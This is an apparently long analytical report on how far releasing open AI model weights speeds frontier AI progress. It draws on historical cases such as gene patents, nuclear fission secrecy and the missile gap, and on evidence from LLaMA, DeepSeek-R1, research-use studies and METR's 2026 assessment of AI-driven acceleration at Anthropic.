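Suppose a field needs 600 useful experiments to reach its next breakthrough and carries out 100 a year, so the breakthrough is six years away. If opening up a tool raises the field's output by 20 per cent, the wait falls to five years. If it raises output by 20 per cent in only a tenth of the field's work, total output rises by 2 per cent and the breakthrough comes about six weeks sooner. If the breakthrough also depends on a machine that will take six years to build, the extra experiments won't bring it any sooner, because the field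 will still have to wait for the machine.

The share of research affected can be small. Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers by 2009 if scientists had studied them as much as the other genes. That figure, before any correction for the quality of Celera's genes, is between 2 and 3 per cent of the papers on all human genes over the period.

Some of the apparent gain may also be existing research that shifted from one group of mice to the other. A scientist who switches from an unrestricted mouse to a newly freed one adds to the count for freed mice and reduces the count for unrestricted ones, so the gap between the two groups grows by more than the amount of new research. Watzinger and colleagues partly address this by measuring whole fields. In fields where Bell had patents, the total number of patents rose by 25 per cent in five years relative to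 similar fields where it had none. Inventors could still have moved between fields, but they weren't simply replacing one citation with another.

Of the evidence in this section, Williams's comparison of genes freed in 2002 and 2003 comes closest to measuring a delay. The two groups soon had about the same number of new papers each year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes freed in 2003. In each year, the record for those genes looked much like the record for the 2002 genes a year earlier. The data are consistent with each year of restriction putting knowledge about a gene permanently one year behind. The corresponding guess for AI models is that publishing weights a year earlier brings forward the research that depends on them by about a year. A larger goal would be reached a year earlier only if everything else it required was ready by then.

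Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. The public project originally aimed to finish by 2005. After Celera was founded in May 1998 with a plan to finish in three years, the public project moved its target to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Many observers credited Celera with the change. Celera may therefore have hastened sequencing while slowing research on the genes it restricted, and Williams says that her estimates cover only the second effect. An argument from her study that openness speeds progress needs to account for the possibility that a closed, profit-seeking competitor sped it up too.

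These studies mostly can't test how release affects investment, because each release covered things that already existed, and the owners had invested before they knew about it. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the mouse study, does report that easier access didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But an academic who makes a mouse for an experiment doesn't depend on selling it. Bell did less follow-on work on its own patents after 1956, but the drop was smaller than the rise in other companies' work. Watzinger and colleagues think the drop was small because regulators controlled Bell's profits, and the settlement also barred Bell from the new industries that its patents helped to create. A closed AI company that loses its customers to a free model has more reason to cut its research.

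Gross's evidence doesn't settle this either. Companies with many wartime secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government war contracts. But the orders also stopped companies from selling what they had invented. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely absent from DuPont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but were as common as other new terms by 1949. A closed AI developer earns money from its weights while keeping them secret, so it has none of these companies' reasons to move to other areas.

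### How far the findings apply to weights

Many people can build on model weights in ways the maker never planned, as they can with gene data, mice and patents, so it is reasonable to expect a release to increase the work that uses the weights directly. Without better evidence, 15 to 30 per cent is a fair starting guess for that increase. There is separate evidence on how researchers use open-weight models.

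The differences mostly make the effect on the frontier smaller or harder to predict. A biologist can do good work with a gene sequence or a mouse in an ordinary laboratory, while a large model's weights are of little use without expensive hardware. Genetics also advances through the work of thousands of laboratories, so a 30 per cent increase in their output is a large change for the whole field. In AI, a handful of companies set the frontier, and outsiders could double their output without any of those companies changing its plans.

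Publication also benefits competitors unevenly. A closed leader can read everything outsiders publish from their work with open weights, combine it with what it knows privately, and publish nothing in return. More outside research could therefore advance the frontier while leaving the leader's margin unchanged or even wider. The studies can't detect this because they track the use of a tool, not the positions of competitors.

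A correct gene sequence is still correct twenty years later, and the effect of the mouse agreements was still growing after several years. Model weights go out of date much faster, so their effect on research would probably peak early and then fade.

### The attempt to keep nuclear fission quiet

The wartime secrecy orders hid information. Gross found that new terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in print until the war was over. But the government could imprison inventors who disclosed their work, while the physicists who tried to stop publication on nuclear fission before the war could only ask others not to publish.

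In January 1939, German chemists announced that they had split the uranium atom. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that if each split released more than one neutron (a particle that can split further atoms), a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results to themselves. The Americans held back their own papers for a time, and British physicists were willing to do the same. Joliot-Curie's group refused, partly because a related American result had already reached the press. The group reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and on April 22 that each split releases about 3.5, an overestimate. Szilard and his colleagues then published too. Within days of the April paper, German physicists had written to two government ministries about the possible uses of uranium,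 and by the end of the month Germany had a uranium research group.

A second attempt to restrict publication was more successful. In June 1940 two physicists in California published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and the British protested. That summer the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it submissions, authors agreed to let journals withhold them, and papers on fission largely disappeared from American journals.

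In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and they reported it in the leading American physics journal. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov looked through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no replies to the discovery and no papers on fission, and the best-known people in the field seemed to have stopped publishing altogether. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

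The episode shows that rivals can learn something when results are withheld. In this case they could because physicists had published so freely until then. Rivals could draw the same sort of inference if an AI company that had always published its best weights suddenly stopped, but they would learn much less from the silence of a leading company that has been secretive for years.

Flyorov's case doesn't show that the silence made the Soviet bomb come sooner. Soviet agents had passed on Britain's secret report about the feasibility of a bomb by the autumn of 1941, months before Flyorov went to the library. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume, but the project stayed modest until August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and proved that a bomb worked. The first Soviet test came four years later. The spying, Flyorov's letter and the American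 demonstration all encouraged the Soviet Union to build a bomb, and there is no comparison case in which one of them was missing, so nobody can say how many months, if any, Flyorov's deduction saved.

It also does not show that secrecy was a mistake. In 1940 the New York group found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging it kept the result secret. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a less pure sample and got a discouraging result. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and Allied sabotage and bombing reduced the supply further. If the New York result had been published, the Germans might have realised what was wrong. But some historians argue that German scientists did suspect impurities and that the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. If secrecy helped, it did so by hiding a detail of method after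 everyone already knew that fission was possible.

### The missile gap

During the missile gap, the United States believed it was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, although it was ahead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only parts of the country, so analysts had to estimate what Soviet industry could produce. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

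In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined, and further missions followed. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower.

Better information corrected the Americans' beliefs, but its effect on what they built is less clear. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes in early 1961, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a much larger force than the Soviet one that had caused the alarm. By then, the air force, the manufacturers and many politicians had reasons to want the missiles whatever the satellites showed.

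The weaker side didn't calm down either. In October 1961 a senior American defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later the Soviet Union was installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think it did so partly to make up for its weakness. This fits the game-theory models in which a large, visible gap reassures the leader and makes a hostile follower more reckless. But it is only one case, and Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

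Ignorance can therefore feed a build-up, at least when a rival is bluffing and politicians at home gain from raising alarm. Nobody can know how much smaller the American force would have been with good pictures from 1957 onwards, since no similar country had them. The comparison with open weights is also loose, because developers choose to release weights and the release gives rivals working technology. The satellites photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union wanted to hide, and the pictures gave the United States no missile technology.

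## Observed effects on AI research, and how many months they could be worth

Outside researchers have been fine-tuning released language models, compressing them and studying their internals since 2019, and in much larger numbers since 2023. It is fairly clear from their papers which research needed the weights, but harder to tell whether any of it advanced frontier AI, because frontier companies seldom say where their ideas come from.

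### Models built on LLaMA

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by one of OpenAI's closed models. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and handled short requests about as well as the OpenAI model. Many similar chatbots followed. In May, researchers at Berkeley tested models of this kind and found that they imitated ChatGPT's style but had gained little of its knowledge. Meta's weights had made it cheap to build a passable chatbot, but none of these chatbots was better than what OpenAI already sold.

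Some of the techniques outlasted the chatbots. Fine-tuning the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, normally took more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory. A team at the University of Washington reduced this to less than 48, which a single graphics processor can provide. Without the weights, Meta's paper would have been little use to these groups, because they couldn't have afforded to repeat the training.

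### What followed DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method together in January 2025. The company's own report contains the best comparison of how much each helped. DeepSeek improved one model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on answers from R1, it solved 72.6 per cent. For a developer working at that size, having a strong model to learn from was cheaper and helped more than having the training method.

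By contrast, the leading developer gains little by copying a model weaker than its own, but it might be able to apply the recipe to a stronger starting model. DeepSeek thought that going beyond existing models would still take better base models and more reinforcement learning.

Other groups tried both routes within weeks. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, divides them into those that fine-tuned a model on worked examples and those that used reinforcement learning with answers a program can check. Several of the best-known projects also appear in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025):

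| Project | Starting model | What it took from DeepSeek | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-32B (Stanford and Berkeley) | Qwen2.5-32B | 114,000 worked answers from R1 | Matched or beat DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters | The weights and the general method | Leading mathematics scores for its size after training on 40,000 problems |
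| SimpleRL-Reason (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters | The method | Better at mathematics than models that had only had ordinary fine-tuning |
| TinyZero (Berkeley) | Small Qwen models | The method | Similar reasoning behaviour on number puzzles, at very low cost |

Only DeepScaleR needed DeepSeek's weights, because its makers continued training one of DeepSeek's models. TinyZero and SimpleRL-Reason trained Alibaba's models, so they could have gone ahead if DeepSeek had published only its paper. Crediting all of this work to R1 therefore overstates the role of DeepSeek's weights and understates that of Alibaba's.

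OpenThinker is a mixed case. Its makers needed R1's answers, but they could also have collected those through DeepSeek's paid service, since DeepSeek allowed people to train on them. The answers were unusually valuable because R1 wrote out its reasoning in full. OpenAI had launched its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but hid the raw reasoning from customers. Google's experimental Gemini Thinking model did show its reasoning, and a Stanford-led team used 1,000 examples from it to teach Qwen2.5-32B to reason. Researchers could therefore use a closed model as the teacher if it showed its reasoning, but they needed a student model whose weights they could change.

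DeepSeek's paper left out some of the details needed to reproduce its results. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the basic form of DeepSeek's algorithm to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47. They worked out several of the missing details, reached 50 per cent in March 2025, and published their code and data as well as the method. R1's weights would not have helped them much with those details, because finished weights don't record how the training went. For the same reason, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the whole pipeline, including the parts DeepSeek had kept back.

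It is also unclear how much later all this would have happened without DeepSeek. In the same week, Moonshot described a similar use of reinforcement learning for its model Kimi k1.5 but did not publish the weights. Anyone who had used o1 already knew that reasoning models were possible. A delay of some weeks or a few months seems more plausible than a year, but that is a guess.

Some of the later research was also less general than it looked. In 2025 a group including University of Washington researchers trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which were equally likely for right and wrong answers. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were for correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama models. Many papers on reinforcement learning had used only Qwen models, and some of their results were evidently peculiar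 to Qwen. An idea that works on one popular open model may not help a closed developer whose model is very different.

### Other developers' use of DeepSeek's designs

DeepSeek's designs were its main influence on companies that train large models from scratch. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. Both models split most of the network into "experts" and run only a few for each token, which saves computation. They also compress their stored record of earlier text, which saves memory. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) from 128 to 64, and trained its own weights. The French company Mistral used a very similar design for Mistral Large 3 at the end of 2025.

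The training method spread in the same way. Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, and said it had not distilled anyone else's reasoning model.

Moonshot and Mistral could have learned all this from DeepSeek's papers and code. The weights helped indirectly, by letting other developers run DeepSeek-V3 and check that the design worked at full size before spending millions of dollars to copy it. These two cases are better evidence of an effect on large-scale development than the small replications of R1. But neither company was at the frontier, so they show that publishing helped followers, not whether it helped the leader.

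### Counting the research

The most detailed study of research use is CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), which looked at eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of the resulting 557 papers, 258 (including 16 duplicates) used a model in a way that required the weights. The researchers then reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that had used one.

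| Use of an open model | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further training on a large, general body of text | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers did several of these things. Researchers using closed models only prompted them and studied the answers, except in eight papers that fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's service. Miller and colleagues had to search for those eight specially. OpenAI let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of training data, adjust a few settings and see a few summary figures. Most of the fine-tuning in the open sample would have been impossible within those limits.

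That contrast arises partly because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, which was bound to make their open sample more varied. The study is good evidence that researchers do things with weights that they can't do without them. It does not measure how much research would disappear if nobody released any more weights, and existing models would still be available.

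Researchers also use closed models widely. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that, in a collection of about 74,000 papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That is 28 per cent of the collection and 48 per cent of the papers from the era of large language models. OpenAI's models appear in 95 per cent of those 20,575 papers.

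Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, nevertheless found that open models are gaining ground. Among papers that used models from a single family, the share using an open-weight family rose steadily, reaching 44 per cent in 2026. Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek account for the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but contributed 44 per cent of the increase in open-weight use since 2023. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37 per cent of the 2026 papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Part of the growth may therefore reflect Chinese researchers choosing local models, which wouldn't show that the models made new research possible.

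Published weights can also improve research without increasing the amount of it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the conclusions of many experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can check only for open-weight models. Researchers also can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company withdraws it.

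### Safety or capability

None of these studies measures how much open-weight research is about safety and how much is about making models more capable. Miller and colleagues chose to classify what researchers did to a model, not why. The closest proxy for safety work is the 27 per cent of papers, about 70, that examined a model's internal workings. This group includes interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs.

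The papers in the sample do not divide cleanly into safety and capabilities research. One team identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for refusing harmful requests, and edited them to make the refusals harder to bypass. Another designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80 per cent of the time, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Fine-tuning papers cover both making models follow human preferences and making them better at chemistry. A team from the University of Virginia and Princeton simplified a common method of teaching preferences and claimed to have produced the strongest model with 8 billion parameters at the time, so its paper could count as either safety or capabilities research.

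Even so, two thirds of the sample involved fine-tuning, usually to improve performance on some task, and more than a quarter involved compression, which makes models cheaper to run. Most of the research probably made models more useful. Interpretability research may still have benefited more from the weights, since paid access to a model is a poor substitute for looking inside it. The number of papers also doesn't measure their effects, and one good interpretability method could matter more than fifty models fine-tuned for medicine.

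### What closed developers take from open work

Closed developers can use outsiders' work without saying so, which makes adoption hard to document. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss is a rare source of evidence, because the company had to explain how those models worked when it published them.

The documentation lists a method called YaRN, which lets a model handle much longer texts than it saw during most of its training. Researchers from Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva published it in 2023. They developed it on Meta's Llama models and reported that it needed about a tenth as much training text as earlier methods. This is a clear case of a leading closed developer using an idea that outsiders found with the help of published weights. The gain was modest because closed developers had other ways to handle long texts, and by early 2024 Google had a model that could take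 in a million tokens.

OpenAI also used FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of a language model's main calculations. Miller and colleagues include the original 2022 paper, by university researchers, among the work that modified GPT-2, and at least seven other papers in their sample used the technique. But FlashAttention's inventors trained their GPT-2 models from scratch, so they needed OpenAI's published design and not its weights.

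In another case, Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, developed a training algorithm called Muon in late 2024, partly through a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version, and OpenAI hired Jordan. Muon also started from public code and a small model that anyone could train. Of these three cases, only YaRN depended on released weights.

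Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that almost all progress in frontier algorithms now happens inside the labs and that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant". *It Is Untenable*, a forum post about the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes this passage and points out that he also expected open models to fall much further behind than they had. He could still be right about where the ideas come from. If open developers keep up by learning from closed ones, the gap could be small even if outsiders contribute very little. Artzi writes that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

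The biggest recent change in the pace of AI progress came with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by these models. OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model as a closed product, and open developers followed.

Ideas also need testing, and this favours whoever has the most computing power. Landay notes that outsiders can't try new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears, even when they have someone else's weights. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

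(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling research labour without adding computing power raises the speed by 46 per cent. Doubling the speed would take about three and a half times as much labour. A thousand academics who download a model bring a lot of labour and few chips, and the companies that might adopt their ideas still have to use their own computing power to find out which ones work at full size.

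### An estimate in months

With some assumptions, this evidence can give a rough idea of how much open weights affect timelines. Suppose the frontier would take 24 months to reach some target if nobody released any more weights, although people went on publishing papers. Suppose also that better ideas account for half of the speed of progress and computing power for the other half. If open weights make ideas arrive faster by a fraction *g*, the overall speed becomes 1 + *g*/2 times what it was, and the wait becomes

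24 / (1 + *g*/2) months.

If *g* is 10 per cent, the wait falls from 24 months to 22.9, a saving of 1.1 months. The saving is about a week (0.2 months) if *g* is 2 per cent and 3.1 months if *g* is 30 per cent. The table also shows the savings if ideas account for a quarter or three quarters of progress.

| Share of progress due to ideas | Ideas arrive 2% faster | Ideas arrive 10% faster | Ideas arrive 30% faster |
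|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 months | 0.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 0.2 months | 1.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 75% | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 4.4 months |

The three values of *g* come from multiplying the increase in outsiders' research by outsiders' share of the ideas that frontier developers use. The studies of genes, mice and patents suggest that open access increases the work that uses a tool by roughly 15 to 30 per cent. If published weights increase outsiders' research by 20 per cent, and outsiders supply a tenth of the ideas, ideas arrive 2 per cent faster. If the increase is 30 per cent and outsiders supply a third of the ideas, ideas arrive 10 per cent faster. For ideas to arrive 30 per cent faster, outsiders would have to supply all the ideas, or published weights would have to affect research far more than access did in those other fields.

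The documented cases of adoption and Aschenbrenner's description of the labs suggest a saving near the low end. A week or two seems a better guess than three months, though nobody has measured the share of frontier ideas that comes from outside the labs. An average also obscures the effect of rare, large discoveries. If outsiders used published weights to find one method as important as reasoning a year or more before the labs would have, the time saved would be much greater than any estimate in the table.

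The estimate depends on several other assumptions. Their effects are easiest to see in the middle case, where the saving is 1.1 months:

- The wait is 24 months. If it is only 12, the saving falls to 0.6 months.
- New releases speed up research immediately. If the effect takes six months to appear, because people need time to do the research and others need time to adopt it, the saving falls to 0.9 months.
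- Ideas and computing power make separate contributions that add up. If they multiply each other, as in Tadepalli's formula, and open weights increase the supply of research labour by 10 per cent, the saving is 1.2 months. His formula covers only progress in software, however, so it probably overstates how much labour contributes to progress as a whole.
- Closed developers invest as much as they would have anyway. If losing customers to free models slowed the contribution of computing power by 10 per cent, it would cancel the whole gain from faster ideas.

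The assumption about investment matters most, because it can determine whether open weights bring advanced AI sooner or later. The economic models give different answers on whether free AI models reduce investment, and a fairly small reduction would outweigh the benefit to research. Anyone who is confident that open weights bring advanced AI sooner must therefore also be confident about their effect on investment.

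If open weights make progress 5 per cent faster at every level of capability, they shorten the wait by the same proportion whether or not AI systems are also speeding up AI research. But feedback from AI-driven research shortens the whole wait, leaving fewer months to save. It may also reduce outsiders' share of the ideas, if the leading companies have better AI systems for doing research than anyone else and far more computing power to run them on.

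### The larger speed-up from AI itself

That feedback seems to have begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of this acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

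The uncertainty is large. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the speed-up lies anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 times if the data include models from other developers. The unreleased models make a difference as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

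Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent figure. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too, because otherwise their extra ideas would go untested. Once he allows for this, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. His claim about computing power for experiments is compatible with METR's, which ruled out growth in computing power for training. On either account, open weights can have contributed very little, because Anthropic's researchers work with Anthropic's own models, which are stronger than any open one.

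If progress permanently doubled in speed, a 24-month wait would shrink by 12 months, compared with the 1.1 months that open weights save in the middle case above. Even if METR's estimate is much too high, a leading company's use of its own AI probably affects the date far more than weights published by others.

Open weights could have a different effect once AI does much of the research. Anyone with enough chips could use a published model that is good at AI research to speed up their own work. The leader would already have a better model, so the frontier would hardly move, but a follower that had nothing as good as the published model could gain a lot.

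METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also contains a small piece of evidence about what companies think their rivals could learn. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. It may have commercial reasons for saying this, and its belief isn't a measurement. Still, Anthropic gave up some credibility for its own safety assessment to keep the details private, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously.

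The redactions concerned how Anthropic does research and how well it is going. They are evidence that information and methods help rivals, but Anthropic could have released a set of weights without disclosing most of the redacted information.

### Forecasts and scenarios that leave out open models

METR's findings changed some prominent forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that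 AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They interpret METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI. At that speed, progress that would have taken 24 months takes about 14. To get from there to a date, they use several methods, including:

- extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments
- extending employees' own reports of how much AI increases their output
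- extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does
- running their existing model of AI progress, but keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's findings.

None of these methods uses the release of weights as an input. Open models may affect the results indirectly, since the trends already include whatever they contributed to past progress. One of the newer methods in the group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), relies on AI companies' revenue, which free models could reduce. But a change in release policy would not alter the forecast without an estimate of its effect on one of the methods' inputs. The November update does discuss theft, another way for weights to reach a rival. It says China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

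The forum post that quotes Aschenbrenner criticizes the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, for this kind of omission. The scenario mentions "open source" once, as something activists talk about, and has no open models in its plot. The post argues that this is untenable because capable open models already exist and several companies intend to keep releasing them. If open models stay a year behind, it argues, any ability that frightens the leading company in 2028 will be available to everyone in 2029.

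Kokotajlo replied that the group had thought about open models a little and had very limited space. He could imagine a minor lab releasing the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, but by then, in the scenario, the leaders would have many superintelligent systems. "One year is already a long time in AI," he wrote, and he thought that during an intelligence explosion a model that far behind would be irrelevant. He added that he wasn't confident.

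The complaint is mostly about misuse and loss of control, so it can be right even if open models don't affect timelines. On timelines, Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive if open models really are a year behind the leader and the leader is improving very fast, because the leader has nothing to learn from a model it overtook long ago. The reply is less persuasive if the lag is about six months, Alexander's figure, and it doesn't apply to an open developer that finds a new method first.

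Another participant in the discussion worried about that. Reasoning had turned out to be surprisingly easy to copy, this person wrote, and DeepScaleR's makers had trained it into a tiny model for about $4,500. The next important method might be just as cheap, and anyone could then learn from one good paper how to turn an ordinary open model into a weak form of AGI. Published weights would give thousands of groups the one thing they still lacked, and an estimate based on the weights' average contribution to research would be badly wrong. The participant conceded that DeepScaleR was awful at everything except high-school mathematics.

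## Observed effects on the number of competitors and the leader's margin

Publishing a model's weights lets far more people run or adapt it, but few of them compete with the company at the frontier. A small number of companies train their own models that come close to the best closed ones, and only they can directly shorten the leader's margin, which is how long the leader could pause development and still be ahead.

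### Running, adapting and training

Open weights have increased the number of people who run strong models. In the survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's figures probably overstate their popularity, because most Claude users get it elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

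Running a large model is harder than downloading it. Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 27 per cent of developers complained of high computing costs. Many people therefore pay a hosting company. One of these, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts this at twice the volume of OpenAI's own developer service at the end of March. Some developers of open models now want a share of the hosting revenue. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models whose licences require a separate agreement from hosting services with more than $20 million in revenue. Such a clause costs hosting companies money but doesn't stop a rival laboratory from studying the model.

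People who run open models affect the race mainly by taking revenue from closed developers. Those who adapt the models are more like competitors, and there are many of them. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. GitHub, the programming site, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. These figures overstate the number of serious developers, since one person can upload dozens of versions of the same model. An adapted model's general ability usually stays close to the original's, so its maker has to wait for the next release to keep up.

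Far fewer companies train near the frontier, and most of them publish weights. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models in its review of 2025 and described the open-weight market as much more crowded. Some of the newer entrants are large companies from other industries. In April 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi tied with Moonshot for the best open-weight score on a widely used index, with 54 points to GPT-5.5's 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On December 1 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which now leads the American open-weight models in the ranking by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

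Some Chinese companies began training large models only after DeepSeek's success, and several came close to the best open-weight models within about six months. This is the most direct sign that a release brought in new competitors. But DeepSeek had published its methods as well as its weights, and its fame alone might have persuaded other companies to try.

A newcomer needs a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train various models. The table converts some of these estimates into dollar costs, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

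| Model | Weights | Operations in training | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |

These costs cover only the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models) use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. A newcomer that starts from someone else's weights still has to run its own experiments to build the next generation. It must also compete with companies whose new data centres will each cost tens of billions of dollars.

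### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka does this with an index that places models from different years on one scale. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

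| Open-weight model | When the weights came out | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day that passes without a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average lag on release days. If a new open model came out every 60 days and each was 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be 94 days.

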